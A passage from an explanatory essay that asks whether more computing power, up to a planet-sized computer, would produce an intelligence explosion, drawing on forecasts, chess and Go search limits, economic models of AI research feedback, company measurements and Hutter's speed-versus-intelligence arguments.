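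- *OmegaStar* is a game-playing AI the size of a human brain. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, had about 100 million parameters. OmegaStar would have ten million times as many, and would train on 30,000 different games and on predicting the contents of the internet.
- *Amp(GPT-7)* starts with a language model of 10¹⁷ parameters. Thousands of calls to the model work together like an office, with some dividing up a task, some doing the parts and others checking the results. The researchers create 50,000 such offices, copy the best and repeat.
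- *Crystal Nights* is an evolution simulator. Since it has only a millionth of Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP, its designers would have to cheat. They could make large brains cost no food, stop wasteful contests such as the growth of ever larger antlers, and put out food dispensers that open only when an animal solves a puzzle.
- *Skunkworks* designs machines by trial and error in simulation. It tests 1,000 variants in each of 1,000 generations, with a million times as much computing per test as engineers used in 2020.
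- *Neuromorph* simulates a brain from a rough scan, filling in the missing details at random. It would run 10 billion such brains for a year each, adjusting them as it went.

Kokotajlo estimated a 90 per cent chance that something in this world would be transformative within five years. Cotra's overall forecast implied a chance of about 50 per cent for the same amount of computing.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, criticized Neuromorph using the example of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. By Kokotajlo's figures, simulating 10,000 worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and cost roughly $3. Shah asked why nobody had done this for a worm if brute force could complete a half-known brain. Kokotajlo replied that a worm might be harder per neuron, because its genes can specify each of 302 cells individually, whereas a human genome can only give general rules for billions.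 Shah thought this might be true but doubted that it mattered much, since even a hundredfold difference would raise the cost to only $300. He expected the Neuromorph team to find that they had to decide how the neurons connect, how signals enter the brain and much else. He thought guessing would produce gibberish, and they would run out of computing power if they tried every combination.

Kokotajlo admitted that he had described how the systems would be trained and left readers to judge what they could do. That is a serious gap, because the large numbers don't show what 50,000 generations of artificial offices would achieve that 500 would not. He also listed ways he might be wrong, including a 20 per cent chance that scaling laws would stop holding before computing had grown a millionfold. Amp(GPT-7) also needs 10¹⁷ pieces of training data, over 300 times the usable stock of public text,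 so most of its data would have to be sound and video.

Of these ideas, the leading AI systems of 2026 look most like a small Amp(GPT-7), in which a language model uses tools, divides up tasks and calls on copies of itself. None of them came from simulated brains or simulated evolution. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), which looks back at Cotra's forecast, reports that by February 2026 AI could do many tasks that take people hours and was close to managing a full day's work. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records had used less than four of Kokotajlo's twelve extra orders of magnitude.

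That makes his 90 per cent look more reasonable than it did in 2021, but is weak evidence that computing power is enough by itself. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected the compute available for training, adjusted for better methods, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Each year, raw compute grew 3.6-fold and better methods made each unit three times as effective. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half the progress came from ideas, although many of those ideas may have worked only because enough compute was available to use them.

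### Chess, Go and the cost of certainty

Brute force has a clearer limit in problems where the only way to be certain is to check everything. Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions. A computer could solve it by working backwards:

1. Label every checkmate as lost for the player who is in it.
2. If a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, label the current position as won.
3. If every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, label the current position as lost.
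4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new labels appear. The remaining positions are draws.

If labelling each position erased 10,000 bits, a Jupiter-sized computer at the Landauer limit would take about 230 years to solve chess. Today's chips, running on the same power, would take about 200 million years. The table of labelled positions would need about 10⁴⁵ bits, or a billionth of Jupiter's atoms at one bit per atom. Hutter says, more cautiously, that the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player but probably not for a perfect Go player.

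Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. Even at one operation per position, a computer with Jupiter's mass running at the quantum bound for the age of the universe would cover less than one part in 10⁷⁴ of them.

Solving a game doesn't always require checking every position. The 2007 proof that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw took only about 10¹⁴ calculations, though the game has 5 × 10²⁰ positions. A similar reduction for Go, cutting the exponent by a third, would still leave around 10¹¹⁵ calculations.

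A planet-sized computer could not search Go exhaustively because the number of possibilities multiplies with each move. Suppose a problem consists of n yes-or-no choices, and the only way to find the right combination is to try them all. There are 2ⁿ combinations, so doubling the computing power lets the machine handle just one more choice. The table shows how many choices different machines could search completely in a year, at one operation per combination.

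| Machine | Operations a second | Choices searched in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All the world's AI chips in January 2026 | 1.5 × 10²² | 98 |
| Jupiter's heat output, today's chips | 8 × 10²⁹ | 124 |
| Jupiter's heat output, Landauer limit | 7 × 10³⁸ | 153 |
| All of Jupiter's mass-energy, quantum bound | 10⁷⁸ | 284 |

Building the first Jupiter computer would multiply the world's AI computing power by 50 million. That would let a brute-force search cover only about 26 more yes-or-no choices, because each added choice doubles the number of combinations to try. A quantum computer using Grover's search algorithm needs only about the square root of that number of tries, so it could at best double the number of choices the search can cover.

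A better method can help far more than a planet-sized computer. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to arrange a hundred names, so no machine in the table could find the alphabetical order by trying them all. A standard method, which sorts small groups and then merges them, takes fewer than 600 comparisons. For many other problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, nobody has found a method that always avoids exponential growth in the number of steps. Most computer scientists suspect that none exists, but nobody has proved it.

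### Good enough answers

Useful intelligence rarely requires exact solutions. A delivery route 1 per cent longer than the best one saves a company nearly as much money, and computers can find such routes for thousands of stops. An engineer needs a bridge that stands up, even if a slightly cheaper one is possible. A Go player can win without playing perfectly, by playing better than the opponent.

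This is a strong reply to the claim that exponential growth makes superhuman intelligence impossible. It is weaker for problems where an almost correct answer is worthless. For example, a guess that gets 255 of the 256 bits of a modern encryption key right still won't decrypt the message. To try every such key within a year, the planet-sized computer would have to run more than 10³⁰ times faster than the Landauer figure in the table.

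The reply also implies that success depends mostly on something other than exhaustive search. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became much stronger. AlphaGo Zero ran only about 1,600 simulations before each move in training, because a neural network had learned which moves were worth considering and which positions were promising. The network learned this from millions of games that the program played against itself, so computing power did produce its judgement, but only through a learning method that people had invented.

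## Can computing power and intelligence drive each other upward?

If AI systems could invent learning methods like AlphaGo Zero's, or design better chips, more computing power would lead to better research, which would in turn lead to more computing power. Good's intelligence explosion depends on this kind of loop. But each improvement uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next one may take more work than the improved machines can do.

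### Infinite speed in four years

Hutter traces Yudkowsky's speed argument to a 1985 paper by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In that argument, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

This requires an endless supply of doublings. If only n remain, the researchers finish them in

4 × (1 − 2^(−n)) years,

and speed stops at 2ⁿ times its starting level. About 45 doublings separate the world's AI chips of January 2026 from a Jupiter-sized computer at the Landauer limit. Even if all of them counted as gains in speed, growth would end just before the four years were up. The last doubling would take less than four microseconds, in which light travels about a kilometre.

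No factory could build anything in that time, so manufacturing would slow growth long before the doublings ran out. If each new generation of chips took three months to make, however fast its designers thought, the 45 doublings would take about 15 years, including 11 years of manufacturing. Growth would eventually become exponential, with computing power doubling every three months, two to three times as fast as the world's AI computing power grows now.

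So the argument doesn't show that speed becomes infinite, but going from today's chips to a planet-sized computer in 15 years would still be very fast. A more serious weakness is the assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

### When does an improvement pay for the next one?

Economists who study research usually let the work get harder as knowledge accumulates. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much a fixed set of chips can do with it, and let R be the amount of research effort. The standard model is

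dS/dt = a R^λ S^(1−β),

where a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly repeat each other's work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

New ideas become harder to find in most industries. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort had risen across a range of industries while its productivity fell. Progress can still accelerate, because more people can work at once and build on shared results.

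Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. Measuring R in suitable units turns the equation into

dS/dt = a S^(1+λ−β).

Growth is exponential if λ equals β and hyperbolic if λ is larger, so it accelerates only when r = λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling the research quadruples efficiency, and with it the number of AI researchers. If r is ½, there are only 1.4 times as many researchers, too few to maintain the growth rate.

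The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes a year and β is 0.5. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one.

| | r = 1.5 (λ = 0.75) | r = 1 (λ = 0.5) | r = 0.5 (λ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 84% | 100% | 119% |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 5.2 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 2.1 months | 1 year | 5.7 years |
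| Time to reach infinity | 6.3 years | never | never |

Even in the last case, efficiency rises a thousandfold within 25 years without any additional chips. Progress slows down, but it doesn't stop.

A value of r above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast explosion either. If λ is 0.15 and β is 0.1, r is again 1.5, but each doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the last, and the whole series lasts 29 years instead of six. A low λ means research is hard to divide among many workers. The economist Phil Trammell raised this problem in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). According to the report's title, limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. The model in Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also treats diminishing returns to parallel labour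 separately from r.

### How large is r?

Past growth gives a rough estimate of r. Efficiency S grows at the rate a R^λ S^(−β), where R is research effort. This rate stays constant only if R^λ and S^β grow equally fast, and r is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists and AI researchers, applies this method to AI. By one well-known estimate, the efficiency of training triples each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, because staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Dividing one growth rate by the other puts r at 1, on the boundary.

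The result is less precise than it looks. Keeping the tripling of effort but replacing the estimate of efficiency changes r a great deal:

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small models) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, the largest models) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham's team) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (Whitfill and colleagues, all training stages) | 1.1 |
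| 10-fold (Epoch AI, all training stages) | 2.1 |

Epoch AI gives an uncertainty range of 2 to 50 for its tenfold figure, which would put r between 0.6 and 3.6. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether to expect an explosion or a slowdown.

There is also reason to expect a lower r in an explosion driven by software alone. All these estimates come from years when training runs were growing rapidly. If the most valuable discoveries help mainly in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the same research would achieve less once the supply of chips stopped growing.

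### Software, chips and factories

Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops. AI improves AI software in the first and chip technology in the second. In the third, it increases chip production, which eventually means automating factories and their supplies of power and materials.

| Loop | Main delay in each round | How far it could go |
|---|---|---|
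| Software | Training a new model | Unknown |
| Chip technology | Designing, testing and making new chips | About 18 doublings of energy efficiency for conventional chips at room temperature |
| Chip production | Building factories and power supplies | About 25 doublings of power to match Jupiter's heat output, or 53 to match the Sun's |

Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first and chip production last. Software also has the shortest delays, since a company can train a model in a few months and then copy it onto every chip it owns, while factories take years to build.

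The ceiling on software is the hardest to estimate. Davidson and Houlden use human learning as one guide. Hutter's range for the brain's computing power implies that a person does between 6 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the first twenty years of life. Grok 4's training run used 80 to 800 times as much, which suggests that training efficiency could double at least six to ten times. The comparison is loose, because evolution gave the brain a head start and Grok 4 knows far more facts than any twenty-year-old. Human brains may also be far from the best possible learners.

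If the ceiling were only ten doublings away, software with r at 1.5 in the example above would reach it in about five years and then stop improving. A developer would then have a thousand times as much effective computing power on the same chips. Getting the same gain from chip production would require building a thousand times as many chips.

Only the production loop leads to a planet-sized computer, because software and better chip designs add no matter or energy. Forethought calls an explosion that needs all three loops a *full-stack* intelligence explosion. It could begin even if the software loop were too weak to accelerate by itself, since the effects of the loops add up. Suppose better software supplied 80 per cent of the feedback needed for acceleration, and companies supplied another 30 per cent by spending their AI income on more chips. Together they would be enough, although neither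 would be alone. The extra chips would still arrive only as fast as people or machines could build factories.

If the software loop is strong enough to cause runaway growth, that growth will probably happen while the world's AI hardware still fits into ordinary data centres. A planet-sized computer could come first only if software improved slowly.

### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

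AI research depends heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training of its models. The rest went to experiments and other work that didn't directly feed into a released product. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers could grow a thousandfold while the number of chips available for their experiments stayed the same.

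Whether this would stop them depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. A standard formula, here giving the two inputs equal weight, combines research labour L and experimental compute E into total research effort:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. If L, E and R all start at 1 and L then grows without limit while E stays fixed, L^ρ approaches 0 and R approaches (½)^(1/ρ).

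| Elasticity σ | Greatest possible speed-up from unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2-fold |
| 0.71 | 5.7-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.91 | about 1,000-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A modest change in σ makes the difference between a disappointing doubling and a transformation of the field.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), using data from four leading AI companies. When they counted compute in the ordinary way, labour and compute appeared to replace each other easily. When they took into account that experiments close to the size of the leading models cost more every year, the two appeared hardly to replace each other at all. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped to write, describes the findings as inconclusive.

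Tom Davidson of Forethought has argued that the shortage of compute would probably not stop a software explosion in its early stages. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training a model of a given ability takes a third as much compute each year as the year before, the same chips can run three times as many experiments on such models. Abundant AI researchers could also plan each experiment more carefully, learn more from its results, and switch to another line of research if one needed too much compute.

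The first of these replies works only if small experiments are a good guide to large models, and the results of Gundlach and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they are. Davidson also objects that estimates of σ from ordinary industries describe small changes in labour, and may be useless for a millionfold increase. This objection is fair, but it leaves everyone without evidence about increases that large.

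The companies could gather better evidence. Cunningham's team suggests giving research groups randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute, or replacing staff with AI labour to save money. It would be even cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A planet-sized computer would mostly remove the shortage of computing power, but the steps of each experiment would still have to run one after another, so researchers might have to wait weeks for an answer.

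### Are the loops strong enough yet?

METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI systems' abilities, notes that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential. To avoid this ambiguity, Cunningham et al. ask about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress would speed up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, did not grow.

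Their test uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Past doublings of effective training compute each added about 4.5 points. Gaining one point therefore takes roughly a 15 per cent increase in efficiency, which requires roughly 15 per cent more research effort if r is 1. The loop sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher raises research effort by 15 per cent.

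Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. When Anthropic surveyed its engineers in 2026, they reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no benefit at the start, their productivity grew 9 per cent with each point. Meeting the threshold would have required nearly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* concludes that the loops are probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

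The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. It relies on people's impressions of their own productivity, and research needs compute as well as labour. An earlier study found that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also has a third of the influence on research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises that effort only 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

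The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. If r is 2.1, as Epoch AI's tenfold estimate implies, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the reported gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. An average since early 2025 also hides any recent increase. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Company spending offers another check. A 2023 estimate implies that one extra point on the index does as much for research as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the effect of extra copies on total research effort depends on how much of the budget already goes on running AI. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 per cent threshold. Companies don't publish the figure, but Cunningham's team thinks it is still low.

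Crossing the threshold might produce only a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall by only half. Other improvements have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several well-known researchers had observed that AI was making real contributions to research but taking only the low-hanging fruit. A robot that quickly clears the lower branches is very useful, but its early speed is a poor guide to how much of the tree it will eventually pick.

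### What the AI companies have measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a rapid change in how the company's staff work. Until 2023 they wrote their own code and documents. They then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding tool, and each person produces eight times as much code.

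Lines of code are a weak measure of research, because an AI can produce them easily and a longer program isn't necessarily better. Anthropic also compared the quality of research decisions made by Claude and by its human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This comparison is more relevant to the software loop, because choosing the right experiment saves compute as well as labour.

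In tests of AI research skills, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to make a program run faster or a model train better, but they often failed at complex debugging. Optimization has a clear score that an AI can try to raise thousands of times. It can be much harder to find out why an experiment went wrong.

OpenAI's researchers are using AI much more, according to the company's figures. In July 2026 it reported that the share of research compute used to run its internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

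Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is probably a small part of what OpenAI spends on each researcher, including pay and experiments. This fits the view that running AI doesn't yet account for half of the research budget, but at that summer's rate of growth, the share could change within a year.

Researchers' spending on AI shows only that they find it worth paying for. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable or productive. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment, METR found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

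The best evidence that computing power and intelligence drive each other upward would be a measured increase in how fast algorithms improve. Nobody outside the AI companies can measure this well, because the companies have published little about the compute used for their models since 2024. In an August 2025 study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median forecaster with a strong record gave an 8 per cent chance.

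In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. His estimate is compatible with a low chance of acceleration, because an AI could do all the work of building the next model and still take as long as people do, or each successor could be a smaller improvement than the last.

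### Do physical limits rule out infinity?

Jafari and colleagues state the conditions for a strict singularity in a general form. Let I be a system's capability. If it grows at least as fast as

dI/dt = a I^p, with p greater than 1,

it becomes infinite no later than I₀^(1−p)/(a(p − 1)), where I₀ is its starting level. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, it never does. The software model above is a special case, with p equal to 1 + λ − β. In principle, a company could estimate p by plotting the speed of improvement against capability on logarithmic scales and measuring the slope.

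Jafari and colleagues then add their physical caps, which include the speed of memory and networks as well as power and the Landauer limit. The tightest cap sets a maximum rate of processing, φ, so that

dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ.

The factor Φ(I) is how much improvement a system of capability I can get from each unit of processing. In this model, whether capability can become infinite on a fixed power supply depends on Φ. If Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I, capability stays finite. If Φ grows as I², capability reaches infinity, and halving the power only doubles the time it takes.

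This loophole is only theoretical, because the capability scale that Jafari and colleagues recommend has a maximum, whatever the form of Φ. The scale uses the ratio of a system's errors on a set of benchmarks to the lowest achievable level, and capability rises by one unit each time that ratio is divided by about 2.7. A system reaches the maximum when its errors are at the lowest achievable level. For predicting text, the corrected scaling formula puts a training run the size of Grok 4's within about 0.026 units of that maximum.

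A tiny fall in a language model's average error can mean a large gain in ability, so few people would conclude that these models have almost nothing left to learn. The scale can therefore rule out infinite capability, but we can't use it to predict how much a finite improvement would change.

Dolgonosov (2026), in *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, builds a limit into the growth equation from the start. If v is the rate at which a civilization produces knowledge, then

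dv/dt = a v²(1 − bv) − cv.

The v² factor makes growth hyperbolic, because existing knowledge helps produce more. The bracket slows this growth as v approaches 1/b, a "planetary barrier" that depends on energy, materials and how much heat a planet can shed. The last term covers obsolete knowledge and effort wasted on false information.

For example, if bc/a is 0.05, there are two steady rates, at about 5 and 95 per cent of the barrier. A civilization that starts below the lower rate gradually stops producing knowledge. One that starts between the two rates accelerates, at first almost as if heading for a singularity, and then levels off at the higher rate.

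The levelling-off follows from the bracket that Dolgonosov chose, so it isn't independent evidence that growth will end this way. But the equation can be used to estimate the effect of a planet-sized computer. Dolgonosov proposes moving energy-intensive industry off the Earth to prevent overheating, which would raise the barrier. If the barrier rose in proportion to power, increasing the power from 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth absorbs to Jupiter's heat output would raise the barrier nearly 700-fold. Knowledge production would accelerate again and then level off at the new limit.

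## Is thinking faster the same as being more intelligent?

Simulated people could live on a computer that keeps getting faster without ever noticing the speedup. Hutter uses this example to argue that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He asks who, if anyone, would become more intelligent under each use of the extra computing power.

### Speeding up a simulated society

Suppose the computer runs simulated people and their surroundings a thousand times faster. Their thoughts speed up, but so do their clocks and their weather, so everything seems normal to them. If they can see the real world, it appears to slow down a thousandfold. If computing power grew hyperbolically, they could live through an infinite amount of their time in a finite amount of ours, and the outside world would seem to them to slow to a stop.

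Hutter is right that nobody inside the simulation would feel any cleverer, but people outside would probably care more about the results. A simulated society of mathematicians would finish a century's work in about five weeks. If better teaching or brain designs would have made its members more intelligent over that century anyway, outsiders would see that happen in five weeks too. So a uniform speed-up can make a slow rise in intelligence fast, even though it doesn't cause the rise.

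The owners could instead use the extra power to add more people. Each person would have the same computing power as before, so Hutter concludes that their intelligence would stay bounded, even with better software. The whole society might still invent things faster, and we might regard it as a single large mind, just as an ant colony seems cleverer than an ant. Hutter isn't sure that a society keeps getting more intelligent as it grows, because he sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

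A third option is to speed up the people and leave their surroundings alone. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster and gets one instrument reading a second has the equivalent of 17 minutes to think about each reading. Hutter grants that this should lead to better decisions, because reflection is a key part of intelligence. But the person gets less new information for each thought, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with it.

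Many AI programs, including today's reasoning models, give better answers the longer they run. Hutter says that in realistic learning problems, most such programs stop improving before they reach the best possible answer. Up to that point, a faster chip can fit an hour's reasoning into a minute, so a customer who will wait only a minute gets a better answer. Hutter admits that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence.

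Finally, Hutter doubts that people outside the simulation would still connect what they saw with intelligence. At first they could record the simulation and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. The simulated society would also have good reason to compress its data to save memory, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise.

This seems too pessimistic, because outsiders could judge the society by what it produced. A beginner at chess can tell from losing that a grandmaster is better, even without following the grandmaster's reasoning. Similarly, if the society sent out designs for medicines that worked, outsiders could recognize its ability without understanding what went on inside.

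### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three forms that a mind beyond ours could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to that chapter, summarizes them:

- A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* is made of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts.
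- A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't.

If one person searches the internet ten times faster, they find a fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner. A fast enough mind could also simulate each member of a group in turn, so in principle it can do whatever the group can. But the group can't match the fast mind when each thought depends on the one before.

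A planet-sized computer would most directly increase the number of minds that could run at once. Running one human-level mind a million times faster would take 10²² FLOP/s by Hutter's upper estimate for the brain, less than the world's AI chips provided in January 2026. The difficulty would be finding components that are fast enough and packing them close enough together, which a planet's worth of hardware doesn't help with. With today's chips, a Jupiter-sized computer could run 80 million such fast minds, or 80 trillion at ordinary speed.

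It isn't clear how much so many minds would achieve together. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people in a single game, though they discussed their moves online and had the help of four strong players. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) uses the game to show how badly human minds combine, presumably because speech carries so little information between them. Software minds might exchange memories directly, so human groups could be a poor guide to what they would achieve.

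As a larger example, one commenter in the reading group reported that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists grew. By that count, the extra scientists had not increased the total number of advances. Others answered that earlier generations had taken the easy discoveries. One of them, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said that the first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize, but within a few years a publishable experiment required stacking flawless sheets and placing wires on them precisely. The commenter's count is weak evidence because it relies on lists of famous discoveries, which may just include a few heroes from each generation. Still, both explanations suggest that 80 trillion minds would achieve far less than 80 trillion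 times as much as one.

Quality is the hardest of the three to get from computing power. As Hutter remarks, humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. MIRI gives the example of showing someone in 1517 the design for an air conditioner. They couldn't have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. A planet-sized computer could train larger models and search for better designs, but with the diminishing returns described earlier. However, Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two. If so, a vast number of ordinary minds might design a better kind of mind, though this doesn't establish how long they would take.

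### Does intelligence have a maximum?

Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turn this into a score for any agent π:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

As in the formula for AIXI, the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate, and simpler environments count for more. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Here the expected total reward, V(π, μ), is between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1. AIXI has the highest possible score. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, would score very low because it could only play chess.

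The formula doesn't include speed. It depends only on which action an agent chooses after a given history, and the environment waits for each action, like a chess opponent playing without a clock. Two programs that always choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a second over each action and the other takes a century. Real environments seldom wait, so a driver who always makes the right decision a minute late will soon crash. For practical purposes, speed has to count as part of intelligence wherever delay does harm.

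If intelligence has a maximum, it seems it can't explode. Hutter's simplest example is a world where people only play tic-tac-toe. Once a player has learned never to lose, extra computing power can't improve their play. Chess also has a perfect strategy.

He then shows how changing the scale can produce an infinity. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, I, rises steadily from 0 to the maximum of 1 over a year. We could also measure it as 1/(1 − I). A score of 0.9 on the first scale becomes 10 on the second, 0.99 becomes 100, and a perfect score becomes infinity. The second scale has a mathematical singularity at the end of the year, but the program plays the same moves whichever scale we use. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible.

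Small improvements can still matter near a maximum score. Hutter suggests that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny lead might decide which of them survive or gain power. Small advantages also add up. A player with a 51 per cent chance of winning each round will win a majority of 10,000 independent rounds about 98 per cent of the time. MIRI calls the general mistake "bounded, therefore harmless" and gives the example of a supernova, which is dangerous even though its heat is finite.

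We don't know how far human intelligence is from the maximum, because no program can calculate K(μ) for every environment. Hutter doubts that humans are already near the maximum, but can't rule it out. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to the weights themselves, because they know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely. Any other weights that added up to 1 would also produce a maximum, but might rank the agents differently.

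### Waiting for experiments

The writer Kevin Kelly thinks that predictions of a sudden singularity confuse intelligence with work. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he argues that nobody can find out how cells age just by reading all the existing papers and thinking hard. Somebody has to do experiments, and experiments on living cells take days, months or years. He says that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He accepts that a superhuman AI would speed up science, but expects nothing much to happen the day after it arrives.

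We can put this in a formula. If a share w of a project's time goes on waiting for the physical world, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1/(w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | Gain if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Gain if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 10% | 9.9-fold | 10-fold |
| 2% | 48-fold | 50-fold |
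| 0.1% | 500-fold | 1,000-fold |

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, made a broader version of the argument in 2017. MIRI quotes him as arguing that our surroundings limit our intelligence more than our brains do, and that brains had never been an important bottleneck in designing AI. He thought that if one part of a system improved itself, other parts would hold it back. He also pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve its great problems.

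MIRI replies that humans differ very little compared with the differences possible between minds. The fact that the cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket doesn't show that no human can. MIRI also guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but had ordinary computers to work on, progress might become 50 times faster. By the formula, only about 2 per cent of the work would still run at ordinary speed. That seems low, given how much AI research depends on long training runs, though MIRI assumes the researchers would switch to smaller experiments.

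MIRI's favourite example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed all human knowledge of Go in three days. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so the games sped up along with the program's thinking. Mathematics and much of programming are similar, but medicine still needs patients because nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to do without them.

Better simulations would reduce the number of experiments, but Kelly answers that researchers must first check each simulation against the real process, which takes as long as that process does. Protein research provides evidence for both views. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, when working out a single shape had often taken a laboratory months or years. But it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over half a century.

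A more intelligent researcher can also choose better experiments. Suppose that one of 1,000 components is faulty, and that any group containing it fails a test. Testing components one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. Ten tests are enough if each rules out about half of the remaining components, and all ten can run at once. The researcher gives every component a different ten-digit binary number. The first test includes all components whose first digit is 1, the second all those whose second digit is 1, and so on. The tests that fail show which digits of the faulty component's number are 1, so the researcher can identify it in one round of testing instead of about 500.

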